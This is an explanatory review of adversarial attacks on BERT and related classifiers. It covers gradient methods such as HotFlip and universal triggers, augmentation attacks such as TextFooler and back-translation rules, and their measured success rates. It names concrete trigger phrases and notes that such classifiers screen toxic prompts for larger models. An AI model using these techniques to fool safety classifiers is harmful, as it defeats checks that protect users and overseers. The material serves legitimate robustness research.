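# Gradient-based and data-augmentation attacks on BERT and its variants

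## BERT, adversarial sentences and what an attacker can see

An adversarial sentence is a slightly altered text that a language classifier gets wrong but a human reader would still get right. For example, a sentiment classifier that correctly labels a film review as positive may label it negative after someone replaces one adjective with a synonym. Much of the research on such sentences concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and its close relatives RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT. Researchers produce the sentences in two main ways. Gradient attacks use the model's internals to compute which changes to the text would most increase its error. Augmentation attacks rewrite the text with methods that engineers normally use to enlarge a training set (synonyms, small edits, paraphrases, words proposed by another language model) and keep the rewrites that the classifier gets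 wrong.

BERT is old for its field, but *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin et al., 2024) notes that models of its type are still widely used for search and classification, and that the model used is often the original BERT. These uses include detecting toxic prompts before they reach a larger model, which gives attackers an obvious reason to try to fool the detector.

### From sentence to prediction

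BERT needs numerical input, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens in *BERT*. They put a special classification token at the start of every input and a separator token between the sentences when the input is a pair. A lookup table maps each token to its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model. BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to, then feeds the sum into the network.

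The network has 12 layers (24 in the larger version). Each layer recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens on both sides of it. The token "bank" starts with the same embedding in every sentence, but its vector after the last layer is different beside "river" than beside "loan". Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing*, call the starting vectors non-contextual and the later ones contextual. The lookup table interests an attacker because it turns a choice of token into numbers.

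BERT acquires its general knowledge of language in pre-training, on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to predict what they were. The program replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged, because the mask token never appears in later use and the model should not come to depend on it. At this stage BERT is a masked language model. Given a sentence with a gap, it produces a ranked list of words that would fit, which attackers later found very useful. Devlin and colleagues also trained the model to predict whether one sentence really followed another, a task that most successors dropped or replaced.

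To make a classifier, an engineer adds a single layer that computes a score for each class from the classification token's final vector and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on labelled examples then adjusts both the pre-trained weights and those in the new layer. This second stage, called fine-tuning, takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips, according to Devlin and colleagues. The victim model is the fine-tuned classifier that an attack tries to mislead. Because the pre-trained weights are public, an attacker can download the same ones the victim's owner started from and build a similar model.

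Fine-tuning computes a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when the weights change slightly. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A gradient attack keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the input embeddings, and looks for changes to the input that increase the loss.

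BERT's relatives keep this scheme and alter the details:

- RoBERTa, by Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, has BERT's architecture but trained for longer on ten times as much text (160 gigabytes against 16), without the sentence-pair task and with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.
- ALBERT reuses one set of weights in every layer and has smaller embeddings, which brought the base model down from 108 million parameters to 12 million, as Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, report.
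- DistilBERT has half of BERT's layers and learned to imitate the full model; Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, measured it at 97% of BERT's benchmark performance with 40% fewer parameters.

ModernBERT, which Warner and colleagues introduced, differs more from BERT. It accepts inputs of 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512, masks 30% of the tokens in pre-training, and has a new vocabulary of 50,368 entries. Differences in vocabulary matter because an attacker who finds a damaging swap among BERT's tokens has to turn the result back into ordinary text before another model can process it, and that model may split the text into different tokens.

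### The attack as a constrained search

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) give the usual definition of an adversarial example in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Suppose a classifier h correctly assigns a text x to its class y, so that h(x) = y. An adversarial example is a second text x′ that is imperceptibly close to x but for which h(x′) ≠ y. Closeness is defined by a measure ρ and a limit ε, and the attacker may use any x′ with ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε.

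Whether the prediction has changed is a poor guide for a search, because almost every small edit leaves it as it was. Attackers want a quantity that shrinks as the classifier approaches a mistake. One common choice is the margin loss:

ℓ(x′, y; h) = max(score of y − highest other score + κ, 0)

If the classifier scores a review at 4.0 for "positive" and 1.0 for "negative", and the safety margin κ is 1, the loss is 4. A swap that moves the scores to 2.5 and 2.0 lowers the loss to 1.5. The prediction is still "positive", but the attacker can see from the lower loss that the swap is worth keeping. Once the loss reaches zero, the wrong class leads by at least κ. The attacker therefore minimises ℓ(x′, y; h) subject to ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε. Alternatively, the attacker drops the hard limit and minimises ℓ + λρ, which penalises every departure from the original. That version suits gradient methods, provided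 that ρ has a gradient.

In this form the attack is untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, distinguish it from a targeted attack, which aims for one particular wrong class. With only two classes, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong class.

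This method works very well for images, which have two properties that text lacks. Changing a pixel's value slightly gives another valid picture, and a limit on how far pixel values can change roughly matches what the eye fails to notice.

Tokens are discrete. The gradient may indicate that the vector for "good" should move slightly in some direction, but there is no token a short distance away in that direction. The attacker has to switch to a real token, perhaps a distant one, and the gradient can be wrong about such large moves because it only describes small ones. Trying every substitution is also impractical. With a vocabulary of 30,000, a sentence of 20 tokens has about 600,000 neighbours that differ in one token and about 170 billion that differ in two. Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) also point out in *TEXTGRAD* that the best position for a change and the best replacement depend on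 each other, so choosing one before the other can miss good attacks.

Keeping the altered sentence close in meaning to the original is the harder problem, and arguably nobody has solved it. The number of changed words is an unreliable measure of closeness, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a good paraphrase may change most of the words and preserve it. An attack can easily change the meaning, as in one example that Guo and colleagues present as a success. The classifier had to judge whether a statement about pesticides contradicted another one, which told readers to respect official limits where they exist. The statement was "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water." The attack replaced "no" with "varying", and the predicted relation changed from contradiction to entailment. A careful human might well stop calling it a contradiction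 too. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) still lists as obstacles that language is discrete, bound by meaning and sensitive to tokenisation.

### Levels of access

How an attacker searches for adversarial sentences depends on how much of the victim model they can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's weights and can compute gradients through it. Gradient attacks need this access, at least to the model on which they compute gradients. White-box methods include HotFlip (2017), which uses gradients to pick which character or word to swap; GBDA, by Guo and colleagues; and TextGrad, by Hou and colleagues. *Learning to Attack* (2020) points out that attackers usually don't have this access in real situations.

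Score access is a more limited level of access, in which the attacker sends texts to the victim model and gets back a probability for every class. The attacker can find the words that most affect the prediction by removing a word, sending the text again and measuring how far the probability of the correct class falls. TextFooler uses scores this way to choose which words to replace with synonyms. BAE and BERT-Attack also use scores this way, but get their replacement words from a masked language model. Most augmentation attacks need score access.

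An attacker with hard-label access sees only the victim model's predicted class. Nearly all queries return the same class, so each one gives the attacker very little information. Some augmentation attacks work with only this access, but *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) found only a few attacks of any kind that do.

The attacker with the least access gets no answers from the victim model while composing the sentences. This attacker is left with a transfer attack, which means making the sentences against a surrogate model they control and then trying them on the victim. Any gradient attack can run this way, since the attacker has the surrogate's weights. Published transfer attacks often need more access than this, though. Guo and colleagues tuned theirs on GPT-2, a text-generating model, and then tried up to 1,000 candidates per text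 on the BERT victim until one changed the predicted class, which takes hard-label access as well as a surrogate.

The term "black-box" covers every level of access below white-box, so it obscures differences in what an attacker can see. An attack described as black-box may still require class probabilities, which many deployed systems do not return. Goyal and colleagues describe black-box attacks as ones that first build a copy of the victim model from its answers. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability.

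### Augmentation as an attack and as a defence

Data augmentation began as a way to get more out of a small training set. For example, an engineer takes the review "a wonderful film", labelled "positive", adds the variant "a marvellous film" with the same label, and trains on both. An augmentation attack makes the same kind of substitution to mislead a victim model. It runs the new sentence through the model and keeps it if the prediction changes or the probability of the correct class falls.

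Adversarial attacks and data augmentation can share software components. *TextAttack* (2020), an open-source Python package, builds every attack from four parts: a transformation that generates rewrites, constraints that reject unacceptable ones, a goal function that determines whether the attack has succeeded, and a search method that chooses what to try next. Sixteen attacks from earlier papers fit this structure. The transformation and constraints also work as a data augmenter without the goal function and search method.

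However, "augmentation attack" is not a standard label. Goyal and colleagues sort attacks by access and by whether they change characters, words, sentences or a mixture, and they list data augmentation among the defences. Hou and colleagues classify most of the same methods as "query-based". "Augmentation attack" refers to the source of the candidate sentences, while "gradient attack" refers to how the attacker chooses among them, so a method can be both. In TextGrad, for example, a masked language model supplies the candidate tokens and gradients select from them.

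To defend a model, its owner can add an attacked sentence to the training data with the correct label. This is a simple form of adversarial training and, unlike the attack, it changes the model's weights.

### Datasets and measures

Five datasets recur in the experiments:

- SST-2 consists of short passages from film reviews, positive or negative, with about 67,000 training examples.
- IMDB has complete film reviews with the same two classes.
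- Yelp has customers' reviews of businesses, again positive or negative.
- AG News has short news items for sorting by topic, such as world, business or science.
- MNLI has pairs of sentences, about 392,000 of them for training; the classifier must determine whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

The basic measure is accuracy under attack, the share of test texts that the victim model still classifies correctly after the attack. Guo and colleagues reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on AG News from 95.1% to 2.5%. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack makes wrong, which here is (95.1 − 2.5) / 95.1, or about 97%.

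Accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank classifiers in opposite orders. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports results for two BERT classifiers under a word-swapping attack called A2T. The accuracy of one fell from 83.2% to 51.3%, and that of the other from 67.5% to 46.5%. The first remained more accurate because it started higher, but the attack succeeded against it more often (38.3% versus 31.1%). The success rate also depends on the attack. Against a third classifier in the same study, A2T succeeded on 25.4% of the texts it attacked and TextFooler on 66.7%.

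An attacker who may rewrite everything can always succeed, so papers also state a perturbation budget, the largest share of words or tokens that the attack may change. Many also report the cosine similarity between vectors for the original and altered text, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Fluency is usually measured by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to each token. A perplexity of 300 means that the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 300 equally likely tokens. Hou and colleagues compared six attacks on an ordinary BERT classifier for SST-2 and found success rates from 82.8% to 93.5% and perplexities from about 266 to 431. All of these measures are substitutes for human judgment, and a sentence can do well on every one of them even if its meaning has changed.

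## 2016 to 2019: using gradients to choose which characters or words to swap

The first gradient attacks on text predate BERT and mostly targeted recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and pass a running summary from each word to the next. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked one that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, credit them with first showing that such attacks work on text.

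### Matching the gradient's direction

The film-review classifier had a dictionary of 10,000 words and an embedding of 128 numbers for each word. Papernot and colleagues computed how the score of the predicted class changes when each number in a word's embedding changes. If raising a number raises the score, the attacker wants a replacement word in which that number is lower, and vice versa. The attack searches the dictionary for the word whose differences from the current word best match these 128 desired directions (up or down), makes the swap and runs the classifier again. If the prediction hasn't changed, the attack moves on to another word.

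The attack changed about 9 words in an average review of 71 words and eventually flipped the prediction on all 2,000 reviews. However, the network had been trained on these reviews. Before the attack, it classified all of them correctly but only 78% of unseen ones, which suggests that it had memorised much of its training data.

This method does nothing to preserve the meaning or even the grammar of the review. Wang and colleagues tried one of its examples on a commercial sentiment service, and the result changed from negative to positive when they replaced "I" with "Excellent". Any reader would notice that swap. The method also uses only the direction of each change. It ignores how strongly the score depends on each number and how far apart the two words are, and both affect how much a swap changes the score.

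### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to estimate how much each possible swap would raise the loss. They started from the one-hot representation of a token, a vector with one entry for every item in the vocabulary. The entry for the token actually present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing token a with token b means subtracting 1 from entry a and adding 1 to entry b. If J is the loss and x is the one-hot vector, the gradient gives this estimate of the change:

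estimated change in J = ∂J/∂x(b) − ∂J/∂x(a)

A model gets a token's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by the lookup table. By the chain rule, ∂J/∂x(b) is therefore the dot product of b's embedding with the gradient at that position. If e(a) and e(b) are the two embeddings and g is the gradient with respect to the embedding, the estimate becomes:

estimated change in J = (e(b) − e(a)) · g

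The formula measures how far the move from the old embedding to the new one goes in the direction that raises the loss. It applies unchanged to BERT because a swap doesn't affect BERT's position and sentence vectors, which cancel out in the difference.

Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers. The current token is at (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −1), so the loss rises if the first number goes up or the second goes down. The attacker is considering two candidates:

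- Candidate A is at (0.8, −0.4). The move is (−0.2, −0.4), and the estimate is (−0.2 × 0.5) + (−0.4 × −1) = 0.3.
- Candidate B is at (2, 0.3). The move is (1, 0.3), and the estimate is (1 × 0.5) + (0.3 × −1) = 0.2.

HotFlip chooses A. The earlier method of matching directions would have produced a tie, because each candidate moves the right way on one number and the wrong way on the other.

The estimate needs only one forward run of the model, to get the loss, and one backward run, to get the gradient. The attacker can then score every token at every position with simple arithmetic. Measuring the losses directly would take a separate forward run for each of the roughly 600,000 possible swaps in a 20-token sentence.

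### When the estimate is wrong

The estimate is a first-order approximation, which assumes the loss has a constant slope. The real loss is curved, and the error from ignoring this grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Candidate A is about 0.45 from the current token and candidate B about 1.04, so the estimate for B is much less reliable.

If the loss curves upwards equally in all directions, exceeding the estimate by half the squared distance, swapping in A raises it by 0.40 and swapping in B raises it by about 0.75, so B is the better choice. If the loss curves downwards by the same amount, A raises it by 0.20 but B lowers it by about 0.35, making the classifier more confident in its answer. HotFlip's scores would be the same in both cases because the gradient is the same.

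An attacker can reduce this problem by using the estimate only to shortlist swaps and then running the victim model on each one, though this takes more runs.

A gradient describes only the text for which the attacker computed it, so the best second swap may change after the first. Ebrahimi and colleagues handled this with beam search. With a beam width of 10, the attack keeps the 10 most promising altered texts, computes a new gradient for each, scores all possible next swaps and again keeps the best 10. A text's score is the sum of the estimates for its swaps, each taken from the gradient computed just before that swap. Three swaps at this width need about 30 forward and 30 backward runs. Measuring every loss directly in the same search would take about 18 million forward runs on the 20-token sentence.

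### HotFlip on characters and on words

HotFlip was mainly an attack on characters. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on AG News with a recurrent classifier that builds each word's vector from its letters. They also allowed insertions and deletions, which they treated as a series of swaps because every later letter in the word shifts by one place. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters but was not allowed to turn one known word into another. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier switch its label for a story about Soweto from "world" to "science and technology", with 95% confidence. Beam search made the classifier choose a wrong class with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the texts. When the required confidence was only 50%, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average.

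These changes had little effect on human readers. In a test with 600 news items, half of them altered, the median accuracy of crowd workers was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the altered ones. The classifier did badly on altered text because one wrong letter could move a word's vector close to those of unrelated words. For example, the nearest neighbours of "loral", a misspelling of "local", included "moral" and "coral". Because the estimate was fast, Ebrahimi and colleagues could also generate altered texts throughout training, which lowered the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%.

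Swapping whole words was much harder, because many of the swaps that raise the loss also change the meaning, and a classifier should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore accepted a replacement only if it was the same part of speech as the original word and the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also left common function words unchanged and did not replace a word with another form of itself. Under these rules, they could fool a word-level sentiment classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. Some of the successes were odd. For example, changing "nice" to "wonderful" made the classifier label an overall very negative review "positive".

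This word-level result is more relevant to BERT, which reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary. HotFlip became well known for its high success rates against character-level models, which are unusually sensitive to spelling.

### HotFlip against BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT

In 2022, Hou and colleagues ran HotFlip against fine-tuned BERT-type models to compare it with their own attack, TextGrad. A masked language model proposed 50 candidates for each position, and HotFlip could change up to 25% of the words. On SST-2, HotFlip succeeded on 56.07% of texts against BERT, 23.30% against RoBERTa and 18.35% against ALBERT.

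They also ran a greedy attack that took its candidate replacements from the same method. This attack ranks words by their effect on the prediction, then tries replacements on the victim model. The table gives both attacks' success rates in percent, with HotFlip's first. RTE is another dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from the other, and QNLI is for judging whether a sentence answers a question.

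| Dataset | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.07 / 87.79 | 23.30 / 91.12 | 18.35 / 88.47 |
| MNLI | 54.44 / 88.17 | 26.36 / 90.43 | 29.14 / 88.66 |
| RTE | 45.51 / 60.67 | 70.25 / 78.81 | 34.97 / 82.52 |
| QNLI | 48.07 / 67.95 | 49.91 / 63.74 | 44.27 / 62.71 |
| AG News | 49.27 / 60.35 | 52.08 / 62.35 | 55.41 / 73.25 |

The greedy attack fooled RoBERTa and ALBERT on SST-2 about as often as it fooled BERT, so HotFlip's results there do not show that the two models are robust. That source of candidates clearly contained damaging swaps that HotFlip failed to find. Raising HotFlip's budget to 30% of the words increased its success rate against BERT on SST-2 only to 59.96%, compared with 90.07% for the greedy attack.

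So the experiments show that HotFlip's weakness is in its search, but not why the search is weak. Hou and colleagues criticise HotFlip for neglecting to choose the best positions and for ignoring fluency. Ignoring fluency can't be the reason for a low success rate, because it gives the attack more freedom. The choice of positions might matter, but showing this would require a version of HotFlip that differs only in how it chooses them.

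The first-order estimate seems a more likely cause. The greedy attack measures how a swap changes the victim's output, while HotFlip extrapolates from a gradient over what may be a long distance in embedding space. This is conjecture, and testing it would require comparing the estimated and actual changes in loss on each victim. HotFlip might also have done better with more tuning, since baseline attacks often get less of it.

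The differences between the models are even harder to explain. The RoBERTa and ALBERT versions tested were much larger than the BERT version, so the effects of size and pre-training are mixed together. The ranking of the models also changes with the dataset. HotFlip did best against RoBERTa on RTE and against ALBERT on AG News, so the steep fall on SST-2 is not a general property of these models.

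Researchers kept using the estimate in other attacks, including attacks on BERT-based search systems. They also later trained a separate model to imitate HotFlip's choices without using gradients. The estimate's best-known use was to find a single phrase that misleads a model on almost any input.

### Universal triggers

HotFlip makes new changes for every text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens that causes a chosen wrong prediction when placed in front of any text from a dataset. The attacker needs gradients to find the trigger, but anyone who has it can use it without them.

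The search begins with a meaningless trigger such as "the the the", which the attacker puts in front of a batch of, say, positive reviews. The attacker computes the loss for the answer "negative" on each review and averages the gradients at each trigger position. The replacement token is the one that minimises

(e(new) − e(current)) · average gradient

This is HotFlip's formula with two changes. The gradient is averaged over many texts, and the attacker minimises the loss instead of maximising it, because the loss now measures the distance from the wrong answer the attacker wants. The attacker then repeats the procedure with the new trigger and another batch until the trigger stops improving.

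Wallace and colleagues compared the actual losses on the batch for several top-ranked candidates at each position, for example 20, instead of just using the top one. Considering more candidates greatly improved the triggers, which suggests that the gradient estimate is good for finding promising tokens but poor for picking the best. They also tried taking a small step along the gradient and then choosing the nearest real token, but this converged more slowly. A weakness of this method is that the token nearest to the end of a small step may well be the one the attacker started from.

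On a set of film reviews, the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. "Comedy comedy blutarsky" lowered its accuracy on negative ones from 86.6% to 23.6%. The search excluded sentiment words, because a trigger such as "amazing" would have been trivial. Longer triggers lowered accuracy more. Accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with one trigger word and 13% with ten.

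SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three classes as MNLI. Adding a single word in front of the second sentence reduced accuracy on entailment pairs, where the second sentence follows from the first, from 89.94% to 0.55%. With the word "nobody", one classifier labelled 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. The triggers worked just as well on a classifier that Wallace and colleagues had not used in the search.

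None of the classifiers in these experiments was a BERT-type model. The sentiment classifiers were recurrent networks, and the SNLI classifiers were ESIM and two versions of the Decomposable Attention model. The SNLI designs dated from 2016 and 2017 and used pre-trained word vectors or, in one case, vectors from ELMo, an earlier context-sensitive model. Wallace and colleagues also found triggers that made question-answering models give a phrase chosen in advance, and others that made GPT-2 produce racist text.

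### How much of this is due to the gradient

The SNLI result depends heavily on a flaw in the dataset. Some words occur so often in the second sentence of contradictory pairs that a classifier can learn to treat them as evidence of contradiction, regardless of the first sentence. "Nobody" has the strongest association. Wallace and colleagues tried other strongly associated words without any gradient search, and "no", "tv" and "naked" each left one classifier with less than 4% accuracy on entailment pairs. Accuracy on contradictory pairs fell much less, by about 8 to 19 points on average. They suggest that the classifiers treat words shared by the two sentences as a sign of entailment, and a fixed trigger can't supply those.

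Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, tested more systematically how much the gradient contributes. They compared gradient searches with the most damaging of 256 random word sequences and the most damaging of 256 random phrases from a text generator. The table shows the attacked models' accuracy in percent with eight-word triggers. The models were a recurrent network for film reviews and ESIM for SNLI.

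| Trigger | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | SNLI entailment | SNLI contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.00 | 82.57 | 89.76 | 79.83 |
| Best of 256 random word sequences | 41.58 | 20.07 | 0.00 | 50.82 |
| Best of 256 random generated phrases | 43.23 | 39.69 | 0.03 | 42.79 |
| Gradient search, Wallace and colleagues | 15.51 | 2.85 | 0.00 | 23.02 |
| Gradient search for natural phrases, Song and colleagues | 26.95 | 8.55 | 0.00 | 26.78 |

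On entailment pairs, guessing which words to use works as well as choosing them with the gradient. The fall in accuracy to nearly zero is therefore strong evidence about SNLI and the classifiers trained on it, but only weak evidence that gradient attacks are powerful. On the film reviews, the gradient clearly helps, although random words alone cause more than half of the drop in accuracy.

### Triggers that sound natural

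A person or a simple filter can easily spot the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues found that its words occur an average of 14 times in the film-review data, compared with 6,700 for words in ordinary reviews. They designed their own attack to produce phrases that would pass as English.

This attack searches over the input to a text generator instead of over tokens. The generator, pre-trained on a large collection of English, turns a vector of random numbers into a short phrase. The attacker computes the gradient of the victim model's loss with respect to that vector and adjusts the vector in 1,000 small steps. A small change to the vector gives another valid input to the generator, so the attack avoids the large jumps between tokens. Limiting the vector's distance from its starting point keeps the generator from producing nonsense. After 256 runs, the attacker picks the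 phrase with the best combination of damage to the victim model and fluency according to GPT-2.

One of the resulting natural triggers, "combined energy efficiency", lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 82.57% to 19.96%. The best unnatural trigger of the same length, "vividly riveting soar", lowered it to 9.10%, so requiring naturalness weakened the attack in this case, but not by much. Crowd workers judged 44% of texts with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% of texts with the old triggers and 83% of unaltered texts.

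A fluent trigger can also change what the text means. One SNLI trigger, "he was jailed", reduced accuracy on entailment pairs to 0.06%. But if the first sentence doesn't mention anyone going to jail, a second sentence that says so no longer follows from it. A classifier that stops answering "entailment" is then arguably right. The crowd workers rated how natural the texts were, so their ratings don't show whether the original labels still applied.

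Song and colleagues also tested whether triggers transfer between BERT and the recurrent network. They fine-tuned BERT on the film reviews and attacked it with triggers made against the recurrent network. BERT's accuracy fell by about 14 points on positive reviews, from 92.86%, and by 51 points on negative ones, from 91.15%. The triggers still worked on a different type of model, but very unevenly. Triggers made against BERT lowered the recurrent network's accuracy by 41 points on positive reviews and 25 on negative ones.

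In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the search method of Wallace and colleagues and added two filters. One allows only common sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, adjective, noun. The other penalises triggers with high perplexity under GPT-2. They report that their three-word triggers lowered accuracy from 91% to 4% on positive film reviews and from 89% to 12% on negative ones.

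However, they did not exclude words that express sentiment. The resulting triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. A person might well call a review that opened with the first trigger negative, or at least mixed. Writing "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews cut accuracy to 38%. Random search with the same two filters found "next worthless misbegotten", which cut it to 9%, so the gradient accounted for only the last few points of the drop on positive reviews. The gradient helped more on negative reviews, where random search with the filters cut accuracy only to 27%.

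One of their other comparisons does support HotFlip's formula. Taking a small step and looking up the nearest token left accuracy on positive reviews at 68%, while the original method of Wallace and colleagues lowered it to 9%. But the paper, which appeared in May 2026, doesn't clearly identify the target classifier and cites nothing published after 2021. Its figures can't show how BERT or any newer encoder would respond to such triggers.

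## 2018 to 2020: synonyms, small edits and paraphrases used as attacks

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can use data augmentation methods to rewrite a sentence and look for versions that the victim model misclassifies. Augmentation and attack both assume that the rewriting is label-preserving, meaning that a human would still assign the original class. Rewrites that break this assumption matter more in an attack, because the attacker keeps only the variants that change the model's answer. Suppose that 5 out of 100 variants reverse the meaning of a review. A good classifier correctly changes its answer on those 5, and perhaps wrongly on 5 others. The attacker then counts 10 successes, but only 5 are real model errors, even though 95% of the variants kept their original label.

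### Random variants and guided search

The best-known augmentation recipe doesn't consult any model. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, combined four operations:

- Synonym replacement picks random words, other than function words such as "the", and replaces each with a random synonym from the dictionary WordNet.
- Random insertion puts a synonym of a random word at a random position.
- Random swap exchanges two words.
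- Random deletion removes each word with a fixed probability.

The parameter α sets the share of words to change. Wei and Zou found that α = 0.1, or two changes in a 20-word sentence, worked well. Averaged over five tasks, EDA raised the accuracy of recurrent and convolutional networks by 3.0 points with 500 training examples and by 0.8 points with the full training sets. Wei and Zou expected little benefit for BERT.

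To check that random edits preserve a sentence's label, "EDA: Easy Data Augmentation Techniques for Boosting Performance on Text Classification Tasks" gave a recurrent network test sentences along with nine edited variants of each and plotted the network's internal vectors. The variants mostly lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence that labels survive, since the network may have missed a change that a human would notice. It does suggest that random edits seldom affect a classifier much, which makes them a poor attack.

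A guided attack uses the victim model to choose where to edit and what to put there. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) measured how much the choice of position matters. Its attack, TextFooler, lowered BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. Changing the same share of words at random positions lowered it only to 68.3%. On AG News, accuracy was 12.5% after the guided attack and 80.8% after the random one. The random version still used BERT to choose each replacement, so fully random augmentation would presumably do even less damage.

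### Misspellings and other small edits

Character attacks rely on readers still recognising the intended word. DeepWordBug (2018) inserts, deletes and substitutes letters or swaps neighbouring ones, and limits the total number of edits. *TextAttack* also summarises TextBugger and a 2019 method by Pruthi and colleagues. TextBugger checks that the altered text's vector stays close to the original's, while the 2019 method adds adjacent-key typos and leaves short words unchanged.

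A single-character edit can change a text's meaning by producing another real word. Deleting one letter turns "an immortal film" into "an immoral film", and a reader has no reason to suspect a typing error. HotFlip's character version excluded such edits. A misspelling that preserves the meaning can still make a text look odd. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, give the example "What haL been the result of this publicity?" and call it nonsensical. Most readers could probably work out the question, but a spelling checker would flag it.

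EDA's operations assume that a sentence can absorb a little noise, and each can fail on a single word:

- Random deletion at a rate of 0.1 removes the "not" from "not a good film" in one variant out of ten.
- A swap can turn "the dog chased the cat" into "the cat chased the dog", which matters if the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.
- A synonym may have the wrong sense. In one of Wei and Zou's own examples, "back roads" became "backward road".
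- An inserted synonym can land where it makes no sense, as "funniness" does in another of their examples.

Karimi, Rossi and Prati (2021), in *AEDA*, object that deletion loses information, so they insert only punctuation marks. Although this should be one of the safest operations because it keeps every word in its original order, punctuation changes can also serve as an attack. Ribeiro and colleagues replaced "?" with "??" and made a question-answering model give wrong answers to 3% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. When the question became "How long is the Rhine??", the model's answer changed from "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000".

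### Back-translation and rewriting rules

Back-translation produces a paraphrase by translating a sentence into another language and back, on the assumption that both translations keep the meaning. Ribeiro and colleagues used French and Portuguese, and queried the victim model with one paraphrase after another until its prediction changed, which requires only hard-label access.

They also needed a way to reject bad paraphrases. A translation system gives each paraphrase x′ of a sentence x a probability P(x′|x), but these probabilities are not comparable across sentences. A sentence with many good paraphrases divides its probability among them, so each one gets a low value. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

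S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

A paraphrase was accepted if S, its probability divided by that of the original sentence, was at least 0.0008, a threshold based on crowd workers' judgments of equivalence. For example, if the system returns the original with probability 0.2 and a paraphrase with probability 0.01, S is 0.05 and the paraphrase is accepted.

They then turned successful paraphrases into find-and-replace rules. If "Which color is it?" fools a model that answers "What color is it?" correctly, one candidate rule replaces "What" with "Which", and a narrower rule does so only before a noun. A filter keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it rewrites pass the equivalence test. A greedy search then picks a small set of rules that causes many errors with little overlap.

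Once an attacker has found such a rule, they can apply it without further queries, as with the universal triggers that Wallace and colleagues found with gradients, but the rule does far less damage. Changing "is" to "was" reversed 4% of a sentiment classifier's correct predictions, and changing "color" to "colour" reversed 2.2% of the correct answers from a model that answers questions about images. Neither was a BERT-type model.

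A rule makes the same replacement in many sentences, but a replacement that is safe in one may not be safe in another. Changing "What" to "Which", for example, can produce "Which is he doing?", and the filter removed that rule. The filter still lets bad rules through. Ribeiro and colleagues report that experts who reviewed 20 rules accepted, on average, only 8.69 as meaning-preserving for questions about images, compared with 17.32 for film reviews.

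### Paraphrases with a chosen sentence structure

Back-translation tends to replace words without changing the grammar. Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* that 28.7% of back-translated sentences had the same top-level structure as the input. They built a paraphrase generator, SCPN, that lets the attacker choose the structure.

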